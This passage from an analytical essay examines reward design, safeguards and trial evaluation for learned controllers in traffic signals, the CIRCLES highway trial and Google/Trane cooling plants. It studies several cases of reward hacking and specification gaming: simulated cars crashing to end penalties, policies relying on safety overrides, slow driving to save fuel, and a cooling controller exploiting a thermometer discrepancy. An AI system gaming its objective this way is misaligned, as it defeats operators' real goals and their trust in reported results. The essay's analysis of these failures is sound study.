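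*Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020) describes DALI, a system deployed at three junctions in Richardson. Each junction has a software agent that predicts when cars will arrive and exchanges predictions with neighbouring agents. The agent lists the timings its rules allow, estimates the total delay under each, and uses the best. When a junction is congested, its agent queries the agents at affected junctions about the effects of a proposed change before deciding whether to make it.

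Reinforcement learning sets only three thresholds in this process: how heavy traffic must be to count as congested, how long it must stay that way, and how many neighbours to consider. A direct search chooses the signal timings, so the trial provides little evidence about policies like Lemgo's that choose phases themselves.

University researchers and city traffic staff ran DALI for 260 hours, then switched it off and measured the city's existing adaptive system for another 260. Average delay per vehicle at each junction was 16.7 seconds with DALI and 27.9 without it, a reduction of 40 per cent. Two of the city staff are among the paper's authors.

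Weekdays, when traffic is heavier, made up 55 per cent of DALI's hours and 73 per cent of the existing system's, which favours DALI in the overall average. This does not explain the whole result, because delay in weekday peak hours alone fell by 44 per cent. But the two systems ran one after the other, so a change in weather or traffic between the periods could also have contributed.

Several problems appeared on the street that had not appeared in the simulator. The controllers' clocks were out of sync, so agents miscalculated when cars would arrive from the next junction. Detectors failed, either freezing in one state or changing at random. When an agent lost contact with its controller, the last phase it had requested kept getting the maximum green time and every other phase got the minimum. Heavy rain slowed communication and disrupted the detectors.

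Torabi and colleagues responded with rules for handing control back to the city's system. A controller returns to that system if it loses contact with its agent for more than two minutes or if communication becomes too slow. An agent can also release its junction by deleting one entry from the controller's schedule. Engineers receive an alert when something unusual happens. Getting permission took two years of simulations, reviews and presentations to city officials.

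### San Anselmo, Toronto and other cities

A controller began operating at the busiest junction in Marin County, California, in August 2025. It tracks cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best signal plan it is allowed to use. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) states that the controller optimises for throughput or safety, but not who chooses between them or when.

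Time spent in traffic there fell by about 30 per cent, saving drivers a combined 91 hours. The entry does not give the period this covers. If 3,000 vehicles an hour each spent a minute at the junction, a 30 per cent reduction would save 91 hours in about six hours of traffic, so the figure could come from a very short measurement. The entry also omits who evaluated the system and what they compared it with.

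Toronto announced in April 2026 that it would install smart signals along part of Yonge Street, starting in May. It planned 50 in 2026 and eventually 300, out of about 2,500 signals in the city. In CP24's *AI-controlled traffic lights coming to Yonge Street* (2026), the city's director for congestion said that in a recent test the system had matched the work of traffic operations staff and sometimes done a little better. Skilled staff adjusting signals by hand are a more demanding comparison than an old timing plan, but the article gives no measurements. The system can extend greens and left-turn signals when traffic builds up, but the article doesn't name the algorithm.

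A project in Ingolstadt, Germany, that ended in June 2024 developed a reinforcement learning controller for a network of signals. KIVI-Projektkonsortium's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)* calls it the first such controller designed for real use that the consortium's members know of, although the one in Lemgo had already run on the street. The Ingolstadt controller adjusts timing limits within the existing signal programs, which keeps the green waves intact. The account of the controller describes training in simulation and gives no results from the street.

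Other projects use AI for different parts of signal control. Twelve signals in Ellwangen, Germany, are part of a test of a Yunex digital twin, a simulated copy of the traffic, according to heise online's *Digital twin controls traffic lights in Ellwangen*. The state is paying the €200,000 cost and plans to evaluate the results afterwards. The City of Bocholt's *Start of the learning phase for AI traffic lights on Uhlandstrasse* (2024) announced that a new signal would spend four to six weeks building profiles of how people move, so that it could give cyclists and pedestrians faster crossings. This is a form of learning, but the city does not describe any trial and error guided by a reward. Vienna plans to use AI at push-button crossings to recognise pedestrians who need more time, as Heute's *Ampel denkt mit! Jetzt steuert KI auch die Fußgänger* (2026) reported in September.

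In the table, "not stated" marks details missing from these public accounts.

| Place | How it chooses timings | Reported result | Evaluator | How staff can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemgo | Reinforcement learning | Vehicle travel time down about 10% | Project team | Conventional program available; procedure not stated |
| Richardson | Search, with three learned thresholds | Delay down 40% | Researchers and city staff | Automatic return to the city's system |
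| Chattanooga | Model predictive control | Delay down 8–32% at midday | Research team | Engineers watched live; old timings restored after each session |
| Hamm | Not stated | Evening tailbacks, no figures | Not stated | City had the system reprogrammed |
| Essenbach | Camera detection and preset programs | Complaints, no figures | Not stated; final evaluation due after a year | Not stated |
| San Anselmo | Simulation of permitted plans | Time in traffic down about 30% | Not stated | Not stated |
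| Toronto | Not stated | Matched staff or did slightly better | City | Control centre can operate signals remotely; details for the new ones not stated |

### How to judge a field trial

The source of the travel-time data can change the measured result more than the choice of controller does. In Chattanooga, Wang and colleagues compared the trial with the week before and the week after. In both comparisons, hourly data from the navigation company TomTom showed an average 23 per cent drop in delay between noon and 1 p.m. Detailed traces from individual vehicles on the same four days showed an overall reduction of 45 per cent. A city should therefore choose its data source before the trial, preferably one that does not also feed the controller.

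Alternating the two controllers by day, in random order, would keep changes in weather or season from favouring one of them. With results as variable as Chattanooga's, about 20 pairs of days would reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points. Testing a third option, conventional control with fresh timings and the same new sensors, would show how much of the gain came from learning.

The results should include the hours when the new controller had to hand over control, because drivers also experience those hours under the system the city is buying. Richardson's 260 hours count only the time when DALI was in control, so its average presumably leaves out bad weather that forced a handover.

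Field trials, like simulator tests, should measure more than average results for vehicles at the junction. For example, traffic counts on nearby streets would show whether drivers were avoiding it, as in Essenbach. Wang and colleagues included the minor roads in their delay figures and kept a camera on a motorway exit to make sure the queue did not reach the motorway.

Their controller's objective covered flow and delay but not energy. Vehicles' energy use fell by only 1 to 5 per cent in the same midday hour. The team planned to use reinforcement learning next, with a reward based on total energy consumption. That would target energy use directly, but delay would then need separate monitoring.

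A trial also has to last long enough for conditions to change. Hamm's signal had run for about 16 months before the evening tailbacks became a public problem, and a three-week trial in its first summer would probably have missed them. Before starting, the city could have set a limit on the extra delay for drivers and arranged for staff to switch programs the same day if the delay exceeded it.

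## Designing a reward for one hundred cars on a public highway

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a group of American universities working with carmakers, put 100 cars with experimental speed control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The project aimed to cut fuel consumption for all the traffic by controlling only a few cars, according to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*. In most of the 100 cars, a learned policy chose the cruise-control settings. Rewarding low fuel use is difficult because a car burns least when it stands still, and the researchers ran into several versions of that problem before the road test.

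Dense traffic often moves in stop-and-go waves. One driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back stop even though nothing is blocking the road. Each car then burns fuel getting back up to speed. A car that leaves a longer gap can slow down gently instead of stopping, and so can the cars behind it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove round a circular track until waves formed. When one car switched to a hand-written speed rule, fuel consumption fell by 20 to 40 per cent.

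### The reward, term by term

The researchers developed two learned controllers. One sets the car's acceleration directly. It was not used in the 100-car trial, but its reward shows most clearly what the researchers were guarding against. Its policy receives the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between them, and target speeds from a central planner. They trained it with PPO in a single-lane simulator, where the first car replays a recorded drive on Interstate 24, the controlled car follows it, and simulated human drivers follow behind.

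The true objective was good fuel economy for all the cars over the whole run. A reward paid only at the end would have been hard to learn from, so Jang and colleagues used a proxy at every step:

$$r_t = -\frac{c_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i \;-\; c_2\,a_t^2 \;-\; c_3\,\mathbb{1}\big[h_t \notin [h_{\min}, h_{\max}]\big] \;-\; c_4\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}\,\mathbb{1}\big[h_t > 10,\ v_t > 1\big]$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_4$ are weights, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

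- **Fuel:** $E_t^i$ is the rate at which car $i$ burns fuel. Car 1 is the controlled car and the others are the human drivers behind it. An early version counted only the controlled car, and some of its policies saved fuel for that car but none for the traffic as a whole.
- **Acceleration:** squaring $a_t$ favours gentle driving. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second costs 9 units, while losing the same speed at 1 m/s² over three seconds costs 3. Jang and colleagues included the term for comfort and as a second proxy for energy.
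- **Overrides:** the car pays a fixed penalty whenever the gap $h_t$, in metres, is so short or so long that a safety rule takes over from the policy.
- **Time gap:** $h_t/v_t$ is the gap in seconds, so 60 metres at 20 m/s costs 3 units.

### Why the car could gain by stopping

Jang and colleagues argue that the fuel term rewards fuel economy, because it adds up to the total fuel burned and the cars drive a fixed length of road. That holds only if the cars cover the road. Suppose a car burns 1 gram of fuel a second at 20 m/s and 0.2 grams when idling. Over ten minutes, 25 moving cars burn 15 kilograms and travel 12 kilometres each. If the first of them stops, the 24 behind it in the lane have to stop too, and together they burn 3 kilograms and go nowhere, which cuts the fuel penalty by 80 per cent. Counting the followers' fuel doesn't remove the incentive, because they save fuel as well.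 The stopped car gains reward without other traffic speeding up, unlike the car that blocked the slip road in the simulated merge.

The time-gap term would not prevent this either. It switches off below 1 m/s, presumably to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, so a stopped car is not penalized for the empty road in front of it. The override rules and their penalty have to prevent it instead.

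### Two rules that take over from the policy

The rules set a shortest and a longest gap, in metres:

$$h_{\min} = 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right], \qquad h_{\max} = \max(120,\ 6v)$$

When the gap falls below $h_{\min}$, the car brakes at 3 m/s², regardless of the policy's output. This rule is meant to keep the time to collision above six seconds. If the formula used the cars' actual speeds, it would let one car follow another at 30 m/s with a gap of one metre, because the gap isn't closing. The formula therefore treats the following car as slightly faster than it is. With both cars at 30 m/s, the following car brakes when the gap is less than 30 metres, or one second of travel.

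The car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² when the gap to the car ahead exceeds $h_{\max}$. If the car stops while the one ahead drives off at 10 m/s, the gap reaches 120 metres within twelve seconds and the rule makes the stopped car move again. The car therefore cannot stay stopped permanently as long as the car ahead keeps moving.

Without a penalty for triggering the rules, however, the policy could keep requesting a stop and let the rules control the car. The car would accelerate whenever the gap passed 120 metres and brake once the gap had closed, creating its own stop-and-go wave. Jang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from relying on the overrides, a dependence that can develop with any safety layer. The acceleration term also uses the car's acceleration after any override, so a policy that provokes hard braking is penalised twice.

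The researchers arrived at this design after several failures in simulation:

| Version | Main change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties on the car's own fuel and acceleration | Crashes, which cut the penalties short, and very long gaps |
| 2 | One point added per step; penalty for triggering a rule | More crashes and long gaps; fuel economy usually worse |
| 3 | Fuel averaged over the car and the 24 behind it | No crashes or stopping; the longest gap the rules allowed; 20% more miles per gallon for all cars |
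| 4 | Small penalty on the gap | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 (cruise control) | Penalty for departing from the planner's target speed | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |

The crashes in version 1 are an observed case of the exploit that grid designers anticipated with blackouts. Version 2 used one of the repairs described for grids, a point for every step, but either the point was too small or training went badly for some other reason. (Jang and colleagues keep this point in later versions in their table but leave it out of the formula above. It matters only if a policy can end the run early.)

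Version 3 also looked further ahead and received the previous speeds of the car in front, so it is unclear which change ended the crashes and the stopping. Its policy still settled on the largest gap the rules allowed, which was 120 metres at 20 m/s. On a busy highway, a gap that long would invite other drivers to cut in, so the time-gap term was added to fix this.

### A fuel model that was too realistic

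The reward needs an estimate of how much fuel each car burns, but a more accurate fuel model can make a worse reward. In a detailed model, fuel consumption jumps when the gearbox shifts. Suppose a car burns 1.0 gram a second at 18 m/s, 1.3 at 20, and 1.2 at 22, because by then it has changed up a gear. Spending half the time at 18 and half at 22 covers the same distance as a steady 20 but burns an average of 1.1 grams a second instead of 1.3. Unless accelerating uses more extra fuel than this saves, the policy with the highest reward drives unsteadily.

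Unsteady driving might save fuel for the one car in the model, but the cars behind have different gearboxes, and for them it is another traffic wave. The project therefore trained on smoothed fuel curves, designed so that a constant speed uses the least fuel. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that the smoothed curves stayed within 4 per cent of the detailed models on flat roads.

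### Saving fuel by driving slowly

Before the trial the researchers compared a dozen candidate controllers, some learned and some hand-written, in three simulated kinds of traffic, with 4 per cent of the cars under control. Two of the learned ones were a low-speed and a high-speed controller. The ranges below cover two versions of the central planner, and all changes are relative to simulated human driving:

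| Traffic | Measure | Low-speed controller | High-speed controller | Combination used on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Fuel per mile | −7 to −8% | −1% | −3% |
| Bottleneck | Average speed | +8 to +9% | +3% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go waves | Fuel per mile | −18 to −23% | +1 to +3% | −17 to −23% |
| Stop-and-go waves | Average speed | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Free flow | Fuel per mile | −25 to −29% | 0% | 0% |
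| Free flow | Average speed | −28 to −34% | 0% | 0% |

The low-speed controller saved the most fuel in free flow, where there were no waves to smooth. It did this by slowing traffic from 72 mph to between 47 and 52 mph. Miles per gallon rose by 34 to 42 per cent, but a ten-mile drive would have taken about twelve minutes instead of eight. Throughput also rose by 1 to 2 per cent, so anyone who checked only fuel economy and throughput would have seen both improve.

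The hand-written candidates in the same table also slowed free-flowing traffic, by 12 to 15 per cent, so learning was not the only cause. The published reward for the cruise-control version penalises the squared difference between the car's speed and the planner's target, but this evidently did not keep the low-speed controller at the speed of free traffic.

Lee and colleagues caught the problem through their selection procedure, in which they judged candidates on fuel economy, throughput and speed, and required that a controller make none of them worse in free flow. They then combined the two controllers, using the low-speed one below 60 mph and the high-speed one above it. This repaired the controller but left the reward unchanged. The leading car drove fast throughout the free-flow test, so the test provides little evidence about how a car leaving a jam at 40 mph would get past 60 with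 the low-speed controller still in charge.

### The version that drove on the road

Ninety-seven of the 100 cars used the cruise-control version. Most were Nissan Rogues, which would not accept acceleration commands from outside, so the team built a circuit board that imitated presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The policy could change only the set speed and the following gap, which had three settings of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. It received a signal when there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to that car. The car's factory cruise control did the braking and following.

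The two override rules were therefore part of training and did not keep the cars apart on Interstate 24. After feedback from test drivers, the project added different limits for the road. The set speed had to stay between 20 and 73 mph, and also between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The 20 mph floor prevented a policy from parking the car on an open road. It did much less to prevent slow driving, because the limit of 15 mph below the car's average falls as the car slows.

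The central planner could also have reinforced slow driving. It combined speeds reported by the project's own cars with commercial traffic data that arrived about three minutes late, and gave priority to the cars' reports. If these cars drove slowly, the estimated speed of their lane would fall, and so could the target speed for controlled cars further back. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report that this happened.

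Drivers could travel with the controller off. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes the cars as having level 2 automation, which a driver must supervise at all times. The project trained 170 drivers and told them to switch the controller on in their assigned lanes. Controllers were active 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday 16 November and 78 per cent on the Thursday, either because drivers did not always switch them on or because they were not always available. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers growing more comfortable and to more reliable communication, although Jang and colleagues also record a server fault on the Thursday that delayed or blocked the planner's targets. Motorists behind the controlled cars could not turn the controllers off and could avoid them only by changing lanes.

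### What the cameras recorded

The trial ran on a highway where 276 cameras track every vehicle along a 4.2-mile stretch. The researchers estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road, rather than measuring it directly.

The test had no good baseline for traffic without the controlled cars. The policy controlled the cars on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. On Monday they used their ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept nearly all of them off the road. Speeds and accelerations varied less on Friday than on Tuesday, but the weather could explain that, and traffic on this road varies a lot from day to day anyway. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) lists average speeds from 27 to 38 mph for six weekdays in the following two weeks.

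Jang and colleagues therefore compared vehicles on the same mornings at different distances behind the nearest active controlled car. Variation in speed and estimated fuel consumption both rose steadily with distance. In a sample from the Friday, a measure of the joint spread of speed and acceleration in slower traffic was 29 per cent lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. These results would be expected if the cars were damping waves.

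The same result might appear if the controlled cars had no effect. The fuel figure is a rate per second, and vehicles close behind the controlled cars were slower on average. If a car at 20 m/s burns 1 gram a second and one at 18 m/s burns 0.95, the slower car uses 5 per cent less fuel per second but 6 per cent more per kilometre. The field comparison thus has the same weakness as the fuel term in the reward, which gives a parked car the best score.

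The vehicles near a controlled car are also not a random sample. Vehicles bunch up in slow, dense traffic, so one near a controlled car is more likely to be in a jam. That alone could make speeds near controlled cars lower and more uniform. Comparing fuel use per mile at the same place and traffic density would be more convincing.

Lee and colleagues mapped fuel use per metre of travel but interpret the results cautiously. They describe as an anecdote one wave on the Wednesday that weakened as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive cars did, and weakened again behind several more active cars. They did not expect so few cars to remove the waves completely. The project's final report, *CIRCLES*, puts the controlled cars at more than 2 per cent of local traffic, about half the share used in the simulations. The controllers were also not always on.

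I consider the field effect plausible but unproven, and its size unknown. The percentages reported for the project come from simulation. Jang and colleagues found a 9 per cent gain in miles per gallon when the deployed controller drove in a replay of congested traffic from this road. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fuel savings of over 15 per cent for a related controller in large waves.

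Later publications have added more about the method and the road than about the fuel saved. The abstract of the February 2025 journal article by Lee, Wang and colleagues gives no energy figure, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, from the same journal issue, covers planning and running the trial. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) examines how much smoothing could reduce emissions, using more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories derived from traffic on this stretch in the summer of 2024, well after the 100-car trial had ended.

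Researchers could get a firmer answer by repeating the trial and switching the whole fleet's controllers on and off at random times each morning. The cars would be on the road either way, and the researchers could use the camera data to compare all drivers' fuel per mile and journey times with the controllers on and off.

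## Handing cooling plants to a learned controller

In 2018 Google let a learned controller run the cooling in several of its data centres without staff approving each change. A later trial with the building-equipment company Trane used a similar controller at two commercial sites, and its published account is much more detailed. Operators want to reduce energy use, and a meter can measure it, but it is not enough as a reward on its own because a cooling plant uses the least energy when it is off. The designers therefore had to specify everything else people want from cooling as limits on what the controller could do.

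### From advice to direct control at Google

According to *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014), the project grew out of neural-network models that Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team, built as a side project. Kava, who ran the data centres, did not plan to automate them at that stage. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* quotes him as saying he wanted engineers to review the models' recommendations.

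By 2016 Google was working with DeepMind, an AI company it had bought in 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. Staff then decided whether to apply the settings.

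The recommendations taught operators some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). In the next version, cloud software reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions, and sends the best permitted ones to the plant, which carries them out.

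Google lists eight safeguards. The software estimates the uncertainty of each action and discards those that are too uncertain. It checks the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the plant's local control system checks the chosen ones against its own limits. The cloud and the plant communicate constantly, and a monitor checks for broken limits. If the controller breaks one, the plant automatically makes a gradual switch to a neutral state. Conventional rules serve as a fallback. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the controller's.

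The second check runs separately on site, so it still works if the cloud software has a bug. Google also limited the controller to a narrower range of settings than the plant could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Operators who can intervene still have to judge whether an unusual action is a mistake. During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, the controller changed one plant's settings in a way staff found counterintuitive. After examining the change more closely, they concluded it was right for saving energy in those conditions, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). But with a tornado possible, an operator might care more about spare cooling capacity than about energy, and a controller that minimises energy keeps only the spare capacity its limits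 require.

### What Google's percentages measure

Google reported that the 2016 system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. Evans and Gao describe the reduction both as "up to 40 percent" and as one the system achieved consistently. They tested the system in a live data centre by switching its recommendations on and off, and published a graph of a typical day.

The saving is much smaller as a share of the whole building's energy. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15 per cent cut in overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. If the computers use 100 units and the overhead is 10, PUE is 1.10. Cutting the overhead by 15 per cent saves 1.5 of the 110 units, or 1.4 per cent. Data Centre Magazine (2026) instead reports a 15 per cent improvement in PUE itself, which would bring 1.10 down to 0.94. That is impossible, because the building would then use less energy than the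 computers inside it.

PUE is also a flawed target because it can fall while total energy use rises. Servers contain their own fans, whose electricity normally counts as computing energy. In a constructed example, a controller lets the server room warm up, which saves 1 unit of cooling energy but makes the servers' fans use 3 more. Total energy rises from 110 to 112 units, yet PUE falls from 1.10 to 1.09 because the computing energy in the denominator has grown. Temperature limits would restrict this exploit. Minimising energy consumption, the aim described in the 2018 post, would remove the incentive if the total included the servers' fans.

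For direct control, Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12 per cent at launch, rising to about 30 per cent over nine months. These figures compare the energy needed for each ton of cooling (a unit of heat removal, about 3.5 kilowatts) with performance before AI control, and the controller worked within the narrower limits, so the results are not comparable with the earlier 40 per cent.

Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data. The nine months included a winter, when the controller impressed one operator by using the cold to produce colder water than normal. The post does not explain how Google adjusted for weather, so some of the rise could be seasonal.

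More recent publications add little information about the controller's effect. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such reported savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. Building design, climate and equipment all affect that average, so it cannot show how much of the efficiency comes from learned control.

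### How the Trane controller chose its settings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane. The two sites were a plant cooling several buildings on a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

In a cooling plant, chilled water circulates through the building and picks up heat from the air. Chillers move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release it by evaporation. Conventionally, a set of hand-written rules, called a sequence of operations, determines which equipment runs and sets target temperatures and flows. The learned controller, BCOOLER, replaced those targets with its own, and the existing equipment controls adjusted the plant to meet them.

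BCOOLER received 50 measurements every five minutes and could change up to 12 settings. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes. No accurate simulator was available, so BCOOLER had to learn from the plant's records and from running the plant.

BCOOLER had ten neural networks for prediction and no separate policy network. The networks, trained from different starting points, predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for any combination of measurements and settings. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each restricted measurement would reach. When they disagreed, BCOOLER treated the prediction as uncertain.

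At each step, the controller generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the fixed limits. It discarded any combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation broke a limit on the measurements. From the rest, it normally chose the one with the lowest predicted power, again adding one standard deviation to penalise uncertain options. In 5 per cent of steps, about 14 times a day, it explored by subtracting the standard deviation instead, which favoured uncertain options, and then choosing at random, with a higher probability for options that scored better.

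Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F and BCOOLER is comparing three options:

| Option | Predicted power | Warmest water predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | Normal choice, at 510 kW |
| B | 490 ± 40 kW | 44.0 ± 0.5°F | Normally loses, at 530 kW; favoured when exploring, at 450 kW |
| C | 470 ± 10 kW | 44.6 ± 0.6°F | Discarded, because the water could reach 45.2°F |

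BCOOLER also explores only among options that pass the check, so it does not try C, even though C has the lowest predicted power use. Trying B shows whether its real power use is nearer 450 kilowatts or 530. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far and used the new predictions to make the next day's choices.

BCOOLER's energy prediction also covers only the next 15 minutes. Letting the water warm up saves power immediately, but cooling it again an hour later may take extra power, which the prediction does not include. The limit on water temperature restricts how far BCOOLER can exploit this.

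### Limits that managers could not list in advance

The reward measured only energy, so the designers had to add the other goals in different ways:

| Missing from the reward | How the designers supplied it |
|---|---|
| Comfort in the building | Limits on measurements such as the supply water temperature |
| Wear from switching chillers on and off | At most one switch every two hours, with a hand-written rule choosing the number of chillers |
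| Even use of the chillers over several weeks | They left the order in which chillers run outside BCOOLER's control |
| Safe operation of the equipment | Limits on settings, checked again by the building's own control system |

There were 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. BCOOLER could always obey the limits on actions because it did not generate combinations that broke them, but it could obey the limits on measurements only if its predictions were right. Luo and colleagues had considered penalizing violations, but found it very hard to get managers to quantify how bad each one would be.

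Listing the limits was difficult too. A manager could tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but had never needed to write down every such situation beforehand, let alone as inequalities. Some limits were complicated, such as a maximum water temperature that depended on six other quantities, some measured and others set by managers, who could change them.

Limits that are reasonable individually can also conflict. Suppose one rule caps a chiller's target temperature at 45°F and another allows it to change by at most 2°F at a time. If a staff member has manually set the target to 48°F, BCOOLER can lower it only to 46°F, which is still above the cap, so no permitted setting exists. At some steps in the trial, BCOOLER found no permitted action and handed control back to the conventional controller while the engineers worked out which limits were responsible. Luo and colleagues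 do not say which limits these were.

Limits that are too strict are harder to notice, because the controller still works but saves less energy. The engineers found several by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional controller, which sometimes took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but was forbidden to take. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them. Trane and the researchers relaxed these limits together.

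Relaxing a limit because it blocks savings is risky, since limits are meant to block some savings. The fact that the conventional controller had long operated outside a limit is some evidence that the limit was unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence if the new controller would do so much more often or for longer.

### A model that predicted well and ignored its actions

Early versions of BCOOLER's networks predicted energy use accurately without using the settings. They had trained mainly on less than a year of records from the conventional controller, whose fixed rules kept many settings constant. Weather and building load explained most of the variation in energy use, so the networks could predict it from those alone.

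Such a network is useless for choosing settings. If it predicts power use from only the weather and the load, its prediction is the same for all 100,000 options, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Testing it on more of the same records does not reveal the problem, because the settings hardly change there either.

The researchers therefore wrote a different kind of test, which they called a unit test after the small checks that programmers run on software. Each test takes a real situation, changes one setting, and compares the change in predicted energy use with the change that engineers expect. The expectations came from cooling experts and patterns in the records. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A network that predicts no difference when the number of chillers changes fails the test, even if its other predictions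 are accurate.

Luo and colleagues eventually tested a few dozen relationships and combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\frac{|\text{predicted change} - \text{expected change}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]\right]$$

The averages run over situations $d$ and relationships $r$, and $\text{norm}_r$ puts relationships with different units on a common scale. A lower score is better. This score became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

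The researchers improved the scores by cutting the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and splitting the network so that each group of predictions used only the relevant inputs. A prediction of water flow, for instance, needs the flow setting and a few readings near the pump. These changes sometimes increased ordinary prediction error, which the researchers accepted to get networks that responded correctly to the settings.

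Even then the networks did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The researchers solved this by discarding the conventional controller's records and training only on BCOOLER's own data, although there was roughly ten times less of it. Because BCOOLER had varied its settings, the networks could learn from this data what each setting did.

The tests depend on the engineers' expectations, so they would count against a network that had found a real effect the engineers had missed, and they cannot reveal errors in relationships that nobody thought to include. They are still a much better basis for accepting a model than prediction error alone, and a buyer could ask for the same kind of test on a learned model of a power grid or a road junction.

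### Two three-month tests

BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days for about three months, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads, and weighted the differences by how much time the plant spent in each range of temperature and load.

The comparison excluded the first two hours after every handover. Otherwise, a controller that left the building warm at midnight would save energy on its own day and make the other controller use more the next day. Excluding two hours may not remove the whole effect in a heavy building that stores heat for longer.

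BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The comparison was fair, because engineers had tuned the conventional controller while preparing the sites for the trial. Both controllers kept measurements within their limits about equally often, and Luo and colleagues conclude from this that comfort did not suffer. They do not report data from occupant complaints or surveys.

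*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes these as savings in the plant's energy, which matches the reward. A building also uses energy to blow air over pipes of chilled water. When the water is warmer, the fans may have to move more air to provide the same cooling. If a plant's power falls from 500 to 455 kilowatts, a 9 per cent saving, but the fans use 15 kilowatts more, that increase offsets a third of the saving. Metering the whole building would show whether this happened.

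The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. In hot weather the equipment runs close to its maximum, which leaves less to optimise. Both tests took place between seasons, so the saving over a full year with a hot summer could be lower. At one site the savings grew during the test, and Luo and colleagues suggest more training data, software fixes, and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons.

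Some of the saving may not come from learning. On the days BCOOLER ran, a hand-written rule based on expert knowledge and past data set the number of chillers in use, which strongly affects energy use. The trial was too short to test each part of the system separately. Running the conventional controller with the new chiller rule would have shown how much the learned part added.

### Colder water and a disputed thermometer

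The engineers compared the two controllers' decisions to find out where the savings came from. The conventional controller kept the water returning from the cooling towers at a fixed target temperature. BCOOLER usually set a lower target, which increased the towers' energy use but reduced the chillers' by more. The best balance depends on load, temperature, humidity and how much equipment is running, and the conventional rules only roughly approximated it.

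A second behaviour involved faulty sensors. Each chiller has a thermometer for the water leaving it, and another thermometer in the shared pipe is used to check the supply water against its temperature limit. With one chiller running, the two should read about the same. In one case the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. With a target of 45°F, the chiller produced water that measured 43°F in the pipe, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading in the pipe up to the 45°F limit and saved energy.

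Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the chiller's thermometer was wrong. But if the thermometer in the pipe read 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F and broke the managers' limit, although every recorded reading complied. Part of BCOOLER's saving would then have come from supplying warmer water than the managers allowed, which would be specification gaming through a limit instead of through the reward. Nobody could tell from BCOOLER's data which thermometer was wrong, but a technician could find out in a few minutes with a separate, calibrated one.

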